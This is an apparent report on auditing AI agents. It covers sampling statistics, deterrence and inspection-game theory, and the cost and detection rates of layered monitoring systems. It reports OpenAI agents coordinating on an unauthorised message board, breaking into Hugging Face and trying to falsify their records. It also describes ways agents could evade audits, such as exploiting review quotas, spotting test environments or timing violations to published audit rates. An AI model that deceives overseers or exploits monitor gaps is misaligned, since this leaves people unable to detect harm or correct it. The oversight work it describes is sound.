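If the runs are equally long, the stratified sample and the simple random sample take the same amount of reading, but the stratified sample includes a harmful run on about three days in four and the simple one on fewer than one in five. This improvement depends on the firm being right about which runs are more likely to be harmful. If all ten harmful runs were among those working on internal files, the stratified sample would include one on only 3% of days, while the simple sample would still include one on 18%.

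The auditor must also estimate the number of harmful runs in each group separately. After 25 days, she has read 3,000, 1,500 and 500 runs from the three groups. Say she has found 30 harmful runs in the first, 2 in the second and none in the third. In the first group, 30 in 3,000 is 1%, which suggests about 5 harmful runs a day among 500. In the second, 2 in 1,500 suggests about 3.3 a day among 2,500. Her estimate for the whole firm is therefore about 8 a day. If she had applied the overall rate of 32 in 5,000 to all 10,000 daily runs, she would have reported 64 a day, because she deliberately read a larger share of the riskiest runs.

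The auditor found no harmful runs among 500 from the third group, but the group's rate of harm could still be 0.6%, which would be 42 harmful runs a day among 7,000. The auditor knows little about this group, which is the largest, because the audit concentrated on finding harm.

If she mainly wants an accurate total, she should divide her 200 reviews differently. The standard method gives each group a share proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's expected harmful rate. With the expected rates in the table, the groups would get roughly 40, 90 and 70 reviews.

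For payments, she can also sample euros instead of runs. If the agents pay out €500,000 a day and she picks one euro at random from each successive €10,000, she reviews the payments that contain the chosen euros. A €100 refund has a 1% chance of selection, a €5,000 payment has a 50% chance, and any payment of €20,000 or more is certain to be selected. This focuses her review on large payments, but it doesn't help her find leaked credentials, which have no euro value in the log.

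### What auditors must do with a sample

The two auditing standards set no fixed sample size. They require a sample large enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptable level, and every item must have a chance of selection. They also allow auditors to choose items by judgement, although IAASA reserves the term "statistical sampling" for random selection evaluated with probability theory. An auditor who picks runs because they look typical may learn something useful, but she can't apply the rule of three to them.

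Some of the rules about what happens after selection would also help with agents. If an auditor testing a procedure selects an item whose documents are missing, and no other test will do, she normally has to count it as a deviation. Similarly, an agent's run with a lost or damaged record should count as harmful until the firm can show otherwise. If the auditor picked another run instead, an agent could avoid scrutiny by breaking its own log. She may replace an item if the test doesn't apply to it, such as a run that the user cancelled before the agent did anything.

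Auditors must also investigate the cause of every deviation. IAASA lets them leave an error out of the estimate as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't affect the rest of the population. If several errors share a feature, the auditor may find and test every item with that feature. At the example firm, a single leak caused by a supplier's contract would be a reason to examine every run that opened a document from that supplier.

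Auditors rarely rely on a sample alone, and the PCAOB describes how other checks can justify a smaller one. Suppose an auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing a serious error if one exists. Suppose also that the company's own controls would miss the error half the time, and that the auditor's other tests would miss 30% of what gets past those controls. The sample can then have a 33% chance of missing the error, because 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 is about 5%. If 0.1% of runs are harmful and the reviewer recognises every harmful run in the sample, accepting a 33% chance of a miss instead of 5% reduces the sample needed from about 3,000 runs to about 1,100.

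The PCAOB warns that this model leaves out some factors. Multiplying the risks also makes sense only if the checks fail independently, and with agents they may not. If the gateway and the auditor use the same reviewer model, an attack that gets past one will probably get past the other, so the auditor should go back to the larger sample.

### Choosing test runs where the logs are thin

A firm about to replace its agent has many records of the old version but few or none of the new one. Suppose the old support agent offered customers an exchange in 1% of runs and the new one will do so in half. The auditor can reuse the old records to assess the new agent by giving each run with an exchange 50 times its normal weight (0.5/0.01). But 1% of the records then determine half the result, which makes the estimate unreliable.

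Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, propose adding a limited number of test runs, or probes, in situations the new agent will often meet but the logs rarely cover. They measure how far the data differ from the new agent's expected behaviour. For each kind of situation and action, they square its share of the new agent's activity and divide by its share of the data, then add up the results. A perfect match gives 1. In the support example, the old logs give 0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01, or about 25. If a tenth of the data were probes, all involving exchanges, the mismatch would fall to 2.6.

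Reducing the mismatch lowers the limit on the expected squared error, which, under the paper's assumptions, is proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of runs. Collecting more old records increases the number of runs but leaves the mismatch at 25. Real probes are harder to design than in this example, because the agent has to reach each situation through a series of possible steps. The paper's method, CAD, accounts for this and redesigns the probes after each of three rounds.

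The tests of CAD used a small maze, a moon-landing game and a driving simulator with recorded traffic from Waymo, the self-driving car company. In the maze, with 100 logged runs, the mean squared error was 8.8 using the logs alone, 0.74 after adding five ordinary runs of the new agent, and 0.085 after adding five CAD probes. With 200 extra runs, CAD's advantage had nearly disappeared, with errors of 0.006 for ordinary runs and 0.004 for CAD. In the driving simulator, CAD did better than ordinary runs in six of seven comparisons. CAD is therefore most useful when only a few test runs are practical. When many are practical, ordinary runs of the new agent work almost as well, at least in the maze.

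Li and colleagues didn't test agents that call tools. CAD needs a numerical score for every action and the probability that the new agent will choose each action in each situation, and a firm whose agents handle contracts and emails would struggle to provide either. CAD also estimates average performance, which a very rare disaster barely changes. The researchers leave estimating unusually bad outcomes to future work.

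### How many records would have exposed the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are a useful test of the formula because so many took part. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. METR reports that OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of runs but couldn't publish the exact number. If there were 100,000 runs, 1.2% of them used the board, and a random sample of 250 records would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of those runs.

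This assumes that every run had a complete record, that each record had the same chance of selection, and that the reviewer would recognise a run that used the board. The last assumption is reasonable, because agents often wrote with great excitement about finding it. With s = 0.8, the number needed rises to about 310. With a million runs instead of 100,000, it would be about 2,500.

The earlier figures matter more, because a check that began after the attack would have come too late for Hugging Face. The table uses an assumed total of 100,000 runs throughout, although OpenAI started some of them only on 10 and 11 July. Its figures also depend on the auditor being able to read the records of unfinished runs.

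| Time | Agents on the message board | Random records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours after the first message, early on 9 July | 76 | About 3,900 |
| Four hours before the attack began on 11 July | 533 | About 560 |
| End of 13 July | About 1,200 | About 250 |

A modest random sample on 10 July could therefore have revealed the message board before the attack. A company like OpenAI could have afforded to read it. METR's whole analysis used about $300 of model time per record, which covered at least twelve separate searches of the records and much other work. At that price, 560 records would cost under $170,000, and reading each record once should cost much less.

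An auditor who found one participant could also have found the others through a simple text search for the name of the board's folder and the two letters with which agents began their messages. The auditing standards describe this kind of follow-up. The third set of records that OpenAI gave METR came from that search, which returned 1,196 runs.

But a random sample would have helped only if somebody had acted on the result. OpenAI says that around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and also found instances of forbidden internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't know that the board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. A random sample would have given OpenAI another warning and more evidence that the behaviour was common, but OpenAI had already failed to make full use of earlier warnings.

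### Common misbehaviour and rare disasters

Common behaviour is much easier to detect by sampling than rare behaviour, as METR's own work shows. METR drew 30 records at random from the runs that had used the board and found that 9 of the agents had received assignments originating with a single coordinating agent. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but it was enough to establish that the agents were coordinating on a large scale.

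METR also searched all of its roughly 1,300 records for agents that tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. A random sample of 30 records would have had only a 7% to 13% chance of including any of the agents that considered it.

Disasters can be much rarer than that. Suppose one run a year at the example firm sends the whole customer database to a stranger. If the firm reviews a random 2% of its runs, it has a 2% chance of reading that one, so it would expect to find such a run once in 50 years. Reviewing more runs doesn't help much, because the firm would have to read 95% of them to have a 95% chance of reading the one that leaked the data. Even then, it would usually learn of the leak only after the data had been sent.

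Sampling is therefore an efficient way to find the mistakes agents make often, but a very poor way to catch a rare disaster. The PCAOB tells auditors to individually examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could by itself make the accounts seriously wrong. For the example firm, these items would include every run with permission to export the customer database.

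## Whether the chance of an audit changes what an agent does

Ticket inspectors check only a small share of passengers, so most people who travel without a ticket on any given day are not caught. Transport companies can accept this because the risk of a fine persuades many other passengers to pay. Tax offices rely on the same effect. If AI agents responded to audits as passengers do, reviewing 2% of runs could prevent much more harm than it detects.

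### When breaking a rule stops paying

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968). A government decides how much to spend on police and courts, which affects an offender's chance of conviction, and how severe the punishment is. A potential offender weighs the chance of conviction and the severity of the punishment against the expected gain from the crime.

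Let g be the gain from an undetected violation, F the loss from a detected one, and p the probability of detection. The expected benefit of a violation is (1 − p)g − pF, while obeying the rule brings nothing. A violation therefore has no expected benefit once p reaches g/(g + F). If the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, the threshold is 10%. Avenhaus (2004) derives the same threshold in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state that might break a disarmament treaty it has signed.

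For an audit, p is the share of runs audited times the reviewer's detection rate s.

| Loss if detected, for a gain of 1 | Share to audit, perfect reviewer | Share to audit, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 49 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 99 | 1% | 1.25% |

Catching fewer people and punishing them harder can apparently save a government money, but Becker gave two reasons for caution in a later lecture. Offenders who like taking risks respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment, and courts sometimes punish innocent people. Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because they make obeying the rule less attractive. If s is 0.8 and the loss is 9, imposing a wrongful penalty of 5 in a tenth of audits of harmless behaviour raises the share to audit from 12.5% to 13.3%.

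Avenhaus applies the argument to ticket checks in Munich, where the right share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that would be 5%. In 1997, the city's treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. But if inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay and there would be no fines, so the number of violations an audit finds is a poor measure of how many it prevents.

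In Avenhaus's model, the fines should cover the cost of the inspectors, and Munich was checking roughly the right share of passengers. He suspects the income from fines fell short of that cost partly because the checks weren't truly random. Regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors and got away. A firm's agents might likewise notice that audited runs are slower or use a different test environment.

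### Inspectors who announce their odds

Becker's account leaves out the inspector's incentives, which are central to inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field. If everybody obeys the rules, an inspector would rather save the cost of a visit, but once people expect her not to visit, some will start to break the rules. In the usual solution, both sides act at random, so some violations remain.

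The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an inspector who has fewer visits than days to cover and an opponent who can count those visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's analysis to repeated violations with different gains. Suppose the inspector has one visit in ten days, and the opponent intends one violation and would lose nine times the gain if caught. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit on the first day with probability 1/19. Each day without a visit raises the probability, to 1/11 on the ninth day and 1 on the tenth.

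If the inspector publicly commits to these odds, the other side obeys until she has visited and then breaks the rule. With these numbers, that happens 47% of the time. A firm that reviews the first 200 runs of the day and then stops creates the same opportunity for any agent that can tell the quota has run out. The firm can avoid this by giving every run, all day, the same independent chance of review.

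An inspector does better by announcing the probability that she will inspect. If she doesn't, the other side sometimes breaks the rule while she still has visits left. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that a binding announcement removes these violations. At a threshold probability of inspection, the other side does equally well by obeying or violating, so inspecting slightly more often makes obeying strictly better. She announces only the probability, and a random device, such as a roulette wheel, still decides each day whether she comes.

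### Roads in Java and tax returns in Denmark

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether audits deter corruption in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, typically about $8,800 each. A project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In areas Olken chose at random, villages learned after receiving the funding but before starting work that auditors were certain to come. His engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and his team surveyed prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost. He counted the difference between this cost and the village's reported spending as missing.

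In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting one. The evidence for this 8.5-percentage-point difference is fairly weak on its own (p = 0.058), and one way of adjusting for differences between areas shrinks the gap to 4.8 points. When Olken included smaller structures such as culverts, the gap was about 9 points with or without that adjustment, so the effect is probably real. Villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, which suggests that the threat of an audit, rather than corrections by the auditors, reduced the losses.

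Almost 20% of the money was still missing where an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but most findings were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which don't prove theft. So p in the formula stayed low even with every project audited. F was also low, because village officials rarely faced prosecution. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head was up for re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

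Some of the misconduct also seems to have moved to hiring, which the auditors didn't examine. In the audited villages, the chance of getting a paid job on the roads rose by 8 percentage points for relatives of village officials and by 14 points for relatives of the project's head. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation, though the officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work.

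Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. A random half were thoroughly audited, and the rest were deliberately not audited. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit. Kleven and colleagues found that an earlier audit substantially raised self-reported income. The letters raised it too, and those that stated a higher probability of an audit had a larger effect.

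Independent records made an even bigger difference. Kleven and colleagues put the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports to the tax office, and at 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. This comparison is less strict than the one between letters, because nobody assigned the two kinds of income at random. Still, NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) attributes the low overall rate of evasion more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. For the shop's support agent, the payment service's list of refunds is a similar independent record.

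### What an AI agent has to lose

A taxpayer who gets one of these letters can estimate the fine. An agent has no savings or reputation among neighbours to lose, so it isn't obvious what the penalty F would be.

An AI developer can act on audit findings most directly through training, by penalising behaviour that the reviewer flagged so that the model is less likely to repeat it. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns a reward of 1 if it goes unnoticed and −9 if the reviewer notices it, while following the rule earns 0. If the reviewer notices the shortcut with probability p, its average reward is (1 − p) − 9p, so training encourages it when p is below 10% and discourages it when p is above 10%. The threshold is the same as for people, but training can have this effect even if the model doesn't anticipate an audit or mind being penalised.

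A reviewer with a good average detection rate may still always catch one kind of shortcut and never catch another. Training will then discourage the first kind and reward the second. The resulting model may look better in every audit yet do as much harm as before, much as the Indonesian audits may have replaced some theft with jobs for relatives.

If the online shop rents its model from a developer, it can't train the agent, but it can take away the agent's permission to pay refunds, rewrite its instructions or switch to another model. These measures help prevent a repeat, but they deter an agent only if it foresees them and has a goal they would hinder. An agent that exists for a single ticket, and whose goals concern only that ticket, loses nothing if the shop withdraws its permissions next week.

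An agent with longer-term goals could lose a lot from being shut down. But it would also be more dangerous, and it could protect those goals either by avoiding violations or by hiding them. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in that were interested in falsifying their records did take later inspection into account, but as a reason to conceal their actions rather than to behave better.

A firm could also tell its agents that it reviews 10% of runs. Models learn from human writing, in which people tend to behave better when they expect a check, so the notice might work even on an agent with nothing to lose. The firm can test this much as the Danish researchers tested their letters. It could randomly assign runs to groups that receive no notice, a reminder of the rule, or the reminder plus a stated chance of review, and vary that chance across groups. A reviewer who doesn't know the group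 assignments would then read every run.

If the reminder alone reduces violations as much as the audit notice does, the firm has found a better instruction but no evidence of deterrence. If the notice works but the stated percentage makes no difference, the agent isn't weighing the odds as Becker's offender does. The firm needs about 900 runs in each group for a good chance of detecting a fall in minor violations from 5% of runs to 2.5%. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so the firm should run the experiment on real work, with the usual safeguards in place. The stated audit chances must also be true, or the firm will train its own staff to ignore them.

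Audits can deter the people around an agent more straightforwardly than the agent itself. An employee who gives an agent wider permissions than the rules allow could lose their job, and a supplier who skips safety tests to save money could lose the contract. The shop and the supplier could also agree that the supplier pays a fixed amount for every harmful run the shop finds, which would give F a value in euros.

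### One disposition in thousands of copies

People differ in what they gain from breaking a rule and how much they fear a penalty, so each increase in the audit rate deters a few more of them. But thousands of copies of one model may respond almost identically. If each copy weighed a gain of 1 if its violation was missed against a loss of 9 if it was caught, and reviewers caught 80% of the violations in the work they audited, raising the audit rate from 2% to 10% would change nothing, while raising it to 13% would stop nearly all violations. Real copies read different documents and their outputs vary by chance, so the change would be less abrupt. A firm still can't assume that a small increase in audits will bring a small improvement, or that the next model will respond at the same audit rate.

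Copies of a model also share the consequences when one is caught. If the firm reviews 2% of runs and a review detects 80% of violations (s = 0.8), a single violation has a 1.6% chance of detection, but if many copies commit the same violation, the firm will almost certainly catch at least one. If it then withdraws every copy, even a 2% sample could deter a model whose goals depend on all its copies, provided the model would lose more from the withdrawal than it gained from the undetected violations. A copy whose only goal is to complete its own task still faces just a 1.6% chance of detection.

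Audits can help a firm even when they don't deter its agents, because the agents are copies and the firm can correct an instruction once for all of them. Fining one passenger, by comparison, does little to correct the others. Since this benefit comes from finding and fixing the problem, the firm can estimate it from the sampling formulas without assuming anything about the model's goals.

### Honest errors and hijacked instructions

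Deterrence works only on someone who knows that an action breaks a rule and can choose not to take it. Some Munich passengers break the rule unintentionally because they have a monthly ticket but leave it at home. Avenhaus reports that including them in the model makes no significant difference to the results. Unintended violations may matter much more with AI agents than with passengers.

An agent that reverses the meaning of a termination clause in its summary has no reason to think it is breaking a rule. A warning about audits might make it check its work again, but the firm could ask for that directly. In the hijacked contract run, an attacker outside the firm gains from the stolen credentials and loses nothing when an auditor flags the agent. The agent would have to recognise the hidden text as an attack before the prospect of an audit could change what it does, and if it recognised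 the attack, it could ignore the text.

Suppose that of the example firm's ten harmful runs a day, four are honest mistakes, three are hijacked and three are deliberate shortcuts. Perfect deterrence would prevent only the three shortcuts. A heavier penalty wouldn't prevent the other seven, and if training applies it equally to honest mistakes and deliberate violations, the model may learn to refuse ambiguous tasks or conceal its mistakes.

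### Whether to publish the audit rate

The evidence from people favours telling them the chance of an audit in advance. Olken's villages and the Danish taxpayers could respond to the threat only because they knew about it, and Maschler showed that an inspector gains by publicly committing to her odds of inspecting. Publishing the rate also lets customers hold a firm to it. OpenAI, for example, has said that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, so outsiders can ask other developers for the same figure.

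A published audit rate is more useful if outsiders can check it. The firm can let them do so with a hash function, as in a tamper-evident log. Every morning it picks a long random number, keeps it secret and sends the auditor its hash. It then hashes the secret number together with each run's number, and reviews the run if the resulting hash is in the lowest tenth of possible values. In the evening it reveals the secret number. The auditor can then confirm that the number matches the morning's hash and that the firm reviewed the right runs. Because the number was secret during the day, no agent could have known which runs would be reviewed.

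One objection to announcing the audit rate is that a low rate encourages violations. With 2% of runs reviewed and s = 0.8, a violation is worthwhile on average unless the loss is more than about 61 times the gain. Keeping the rate secret helps if people overestimate how much the firm checks, but they may also underestimate it. In Denmark, people reported more income after a tax audit, which suggests that some had underestimated the risk.

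Detailed audit rates are riskier to publish than an overall figure. The stratified sample described earlier covers nearly a quarter of the runs that may pay money, but hardly any of those that work on internal files. An attacker who knew this would aim a poisoned document at the runs that work on internal files. Olken's result suggests that insiders will also shift their misconduct to whatever the auditors ignore.

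A fixed rate can also prevent a firm from reacting to what it learns. *Commitment versus Flexibility* analyses this choice for an enforcement authority that can't commit in advance to a response for every situation. If the authority binds itself, it gains the benefits of a known policy but loses the freedom to decide after seeing what an offender has done. A firm can keep much of both by publishing a minimum rate. For example, it can promise to review at least 10% of runs at random and still read every run that opened a suspicious document.

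Publishing audit rates carries a further risk with AI agents, because the rates can end up in the text on which developers train later models. A model that tries to avoid oversight could use them to decide when to act. A published rate of 2% could make such a model more likely to act if it had otherwise assumed that somebody reads everything, while a rate of 99.9% would give it little encouragement.

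A firm should publish its minimum audit rate if it reviews nearly everything or can make an agent's expected loss from misbehaving clearly exceed the gain. A firm that can review only 2% of its agents' work would deter little by publishing its rate. It still owes its customers and auditors an accurate account of its coverage, including the rate for each kind of run, but it can share these figures in confidence and keep them out of its agents' instructions and files.

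## Deciding which actions get expensive review

A firm that can have only part of its agents' work read closely can use risk-based selection, which picks runs or actions by signs of danger rather than at random. The stratified sample did this crudely by favouring runs with permission to pay money. A finer version selects individual actions based on what the agent is doing.

### Three layers of review

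Such systems usually have three layers. A check that takes little compute covers every action and selects some for a reviewer model, which then selects a few cases for people. At the example firm, rules might check all 80,000 actions a day, a model might review 20,000 of them, and staff might see 50 cases. These rules only select actions for closer review and, unlike gateway rules, don't allow or refuse calls.

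*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a program that Viola and Jones wrote in 2001 to find objects in images. The program's first test used very little computation and ruled out the vast majority of candidates, so only the doubtful ones needed heavier computation.

The first layer can flag some harmless actions without much harm, because each false alarm uses only a little extra computing and doesn't stop anyone's work. But a harmful action it misses usually goes undetected, because no later layer examines it. If the rules select 90% of harmful runs and the reviewer model recognises 80% of those, the system catches 72%. Even with a perfect reviewer model, it couldn't catch more than 90%.

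Having a model review every action costs more than it may seem, because the model needs the earlier actions as context. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) shows that if a monitor re-reads the whole run at each step, the amount it reads grows with the square of the run's length. For a run of 8 equally long actions, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 actions' worth of text, and for a run of 200, it reads 20,100. A firm can limit this by showing the model only recent actions, which risks leaving out an important earlier one, or by calling the model less often.

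Rules can make many of those calls unnecessary. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed rules settled 74.2% of steps and sent the rest to a model, which cut the cost by about three quarters. The saving barely changed when the share of harmful runs rose from 1% to 20%, because the complexity of harmless work determined how many steps the rules couldn't settle. A firm can therefore estimate its review costs from ordinary traffic. Detection rates are still needed to judge whether the rules settled those steps correctly.

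### The Purdue test of selective review

Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University measured both cost and detection. The agents in their recorded runs had a command line, a browser and a chat channel with simulated colleagues, some of whom pressed them to do unsafe things. The researchers kept a run only if an automatic check of the outcome and an AI judge gave the same verdict, safe or unsafe. That left 149 runs for the final test, 81 of them unsafe.

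Their selection rules matched either a single action, such as a shell command containing a certain pattern, or a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context followed by a transfer out of the system. The researchers started with one rule that selected every action able to change something or send information out, and with general instructions for the reviewer model. They then used a second model to write better rules and instructions over five rounds, using examples of harmful runs that the system had missed and harmless ones that it had flagged.

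The researchers accepted a proposal only if it raised this score:

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens per run ÷ tokens per run at the start)

The system initially scored 0.325 (0.475 − 0.050 − 0.1) on the 80 runs used for tuning. After five rounds, it caught 95% of the harmful runs, raised false alarms on 7.5% of the harmless ones and used less than half the tokens, for a score of 0.829. Because token use has a weight of 0.1, eliminating it entirely would raise the score as much as a ten-percentage-point increase in detection.

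On the test runs, whose tasks had played no part in the tuning, the results were lower but still good.

| What the reviewer model examined | Unsafe runs caught, of 81 | False alarms, of 68 safe runs | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 66 (81.5%) | 8 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Selected actions, before tuning | 30 (37.0%) | 9 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Selected actions, after tuning | 59 (72.8%) | 4 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

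In the middle row, the model before tuning still reviewed 6.64 actions per run, yet it caught fewer than half as many unsafe runs as the full audit. Skipped actions are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The general instructions were probably the main problem, which suggests that a firm should improve the reviewer model's instructions before changing how many actions it reviews.

Better selection rules could have helped with only five of the ten unsafe runs that the full audit alone caught. In the other five, the reviewer model was given the relevant actions but rated them as less serious than they were.

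### How far to trust the comparison

The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned selection missed, but its total is only seven higher, so selection must have caught three that the full audit missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would occur about 9% of the time, so the test is too small to show whether one is better. The full audit should do better, because it covers the actions that selection picks out as well as the rest. The three exceptions may come from chance variation in the model's verdicts, or from the description of the rule that fired, which the model reads only under selection.

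The full audit's lead also depends on the rule that three "suspicious" verdicts flag a run. If only a "malicious" verdict had counted, the full audit would have caught 61.7% of unsafe runs and the tuned selection 63.0%. The rule also accounted for three of the full audit's eight false alarms.

Another problem is that the reviewer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sometimes didn't review at all, because its provider's safety filter rejected some requests whose records contained harmful material. In one case, the filter was triggered by a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently" every few seconds, and the request went through once the researchers removed that word. Zhang and colleagues counted every rejection as a detection, and 14 of the 59 detections under selection were based only on rejections. If rejections aren't counted, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6% under selection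 and 64.2% under the full audit.

Treating a rejection as an alarm is still sensible, since 14 of the 15 runs with rejections under selection were unsafe. But a firm whose agents do legitimate security work might get many rejections on harmless runs. The firm also can't expect an explanation from a reviewer that declined to read the record.

The false-alarm rate of 5.9% is the least certain figure. It comes from four runs out of 68, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 14%. On a separate validation set, the same rules and instructions flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs (24.2%), twice as many as before tuning. That set should have been easier, because most of its tasks had appeared in the tuning data. Zhang and colleagues explain the result by noting that the set included harmless runs that were repeatedly judged "suspicious". A firm's ordinary work may well include such runs.

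The agents in the recordings ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. A current model might make fewer careless mistakes and hide deliberate ones better. The researchers replayed finished runs, so they also couldn't see what an agent would do after being blocked. They ran two simulated multi-agent systems themselves, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs in each. Selection flagged every attack with no false alarms, and it used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than a full audit. These results are encouraging, but catching ten attacks out of ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

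### Selection against a random choice at the same cost

Despite these doubts, selection detects far more harmful runs than random auditing does with the same number of tokens. Tuned selection used 14,600 tokens per run, which would be enough to audit every action in a random 30.5% of runs and none in the rest. That random audit would detect 30.5% of 81.5%, or about 25% of harmful runs, compared with 72.8% under selection. The pessimistic estimate for selection, 55.6%, is still more than twice the random audit's rate.

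The random choice would raise false alarms on about 3.6% of harmless runs instead of 5.9%, because it involves less reading. It would also let the firm use the sampling formulas to estimate how much harm there is. Selection by rules doesn't allow this, because the runs it flags aren't representative of all runs.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Over half the runs in the Purdue test were unsafe, but only 10 in 10,000 are harmful at the example firm, so most alarms there would be false. A full audit with the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the test would flag about 8 of the 10 harmful runs and 1,180 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 146 would be real. Selection would flag about 7 harmful runs and 590 harmless ones, or one real case in 82 alarms. With the validation set's false-alarm rate of 24.2%, it would produce about 2,400 false alarms a day.

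Somebody has to investigate all of these alarms. Suppose each takes ten minutes and the person's time costs the firm $60 an hour. Suppose also that the reviewer model costs $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 per million for input that the provider has stored from an earlier request, and $15 per million for output. Zhang and colleagues give the token counts for each type, so we can calculate the daily bill.

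| Per day, for 10,000 runs | Every action reviewed | Tuned selection | Random 30.5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged, of 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| False alarms | 1,180 | 590 | 360 |
| Cost of tokens | $1,090 | $360 | $330 |
| Staff hours | 198 | 99 | 60 |
| Cost of staff | $11,900 | $6,000 | $3,600 |

The firm's constraint is staff time. A full audit would keep about 25 people busy, and they would cost eleven times as much as the tokens. Selecting actions for review saves $730 a day on tokens and nearly $6,000 on staff, so its lower false-alarm rate saves far more than its lower token count. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed prices. Tokens would cost more than staff in the full audit only if staff dealt with each alarm in under a minute. *StepShield* assumes a much cheaper reviewer model, at $0.0003 per step, which could read all 80,000 actions for $24.

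The score J used in the tuning therefore suits such a firm badly, because it gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. At the firm, a point of detection is one extra harmful run caught every ten days, while a point of false alarms is 100 extra false alarms every day. A firm that tunes its own rules should put a price on each and use those prices as weights. With the numbers above, each day a full audit catches 0.87 more harmful runs than selection and costs about $6,600 more, so it pays only if catching one of these runs is worth more than about $7,600. That is usually true of a leaked customer database but never of a mistaken €40 refund.

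Two people working eight-hour days can handle about 96 alarms a day at ten minutes each. To stay within that limit, the firm needs a false-alarm rate below 1% of runs, several times lower than the Purdue system achieved.

### Getting the alarms down to what people can read

One way is to have a model recheck, more carefully, whatever the first check flagged. In Claude Code's auto mode, this second check removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. If it worked equally well on the Purdue system's alarms, the firm's 590 false alarms would fall to about 28 a day, and the system would catch 6 or 7 harmful runs instead of 7. One person could then read everything that remained. This is only a rough estimate, because the two systems judge different things. If each rereading cost as much as a full audit, rereading the 600 or so flagged runs would add only about $65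 a day. Anthropic reduces the cost further by giving both stages the same text except for the final instruction, so the second can reuse nearly all the processing from the first.

Another way is to let the agent deal with false alarms. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This works well for a coding agent, which can often reach the same goal by other means. It doesn't help when a reviewer reads the record the next day. It also gives a hijacked agent a few more tries, so the limits have to be low.

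The quick check that decides which runs get closer review can also be a statistical program instead of a set of rules. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for false successes, runs in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it failed. A small classifier, using the words in each run's record, and a reviewer model each ranked the runs by suspicion. When each could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the reviewer model only 13%, hardly better than picking runs at random. The classifier took about a thousandth of a second per run and the reviewer model about four seconds.

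So the more expensive check isn't always better, at least for ranking. But such a classifier learns from labelled examples, and a firm may have few examples of the harms it fears most. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms, even though false successes made up roughly 7% of all runs, which is common. If only 0.1% of runs were harmful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 99 in 100 flags false.

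Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recommend first deciding which agents need close monitoring. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications, and they argue that firms currently let engineering budgets determine this choice. They point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and miss important ones, and 71% suffer from burnout. Such tiers reduce the number of alarms, but they depend on someone having judged the risks correctly. In the contract run, the leak began with a request to summarise a document, so agents in the low tier should still get the cheap check.

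### The falling cost of screening everything

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how little compute that first check can need. These programs screen conversations with Claude for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, especially with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples generated from a set of written rules, or "constitution". The version in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the second generation adds about 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

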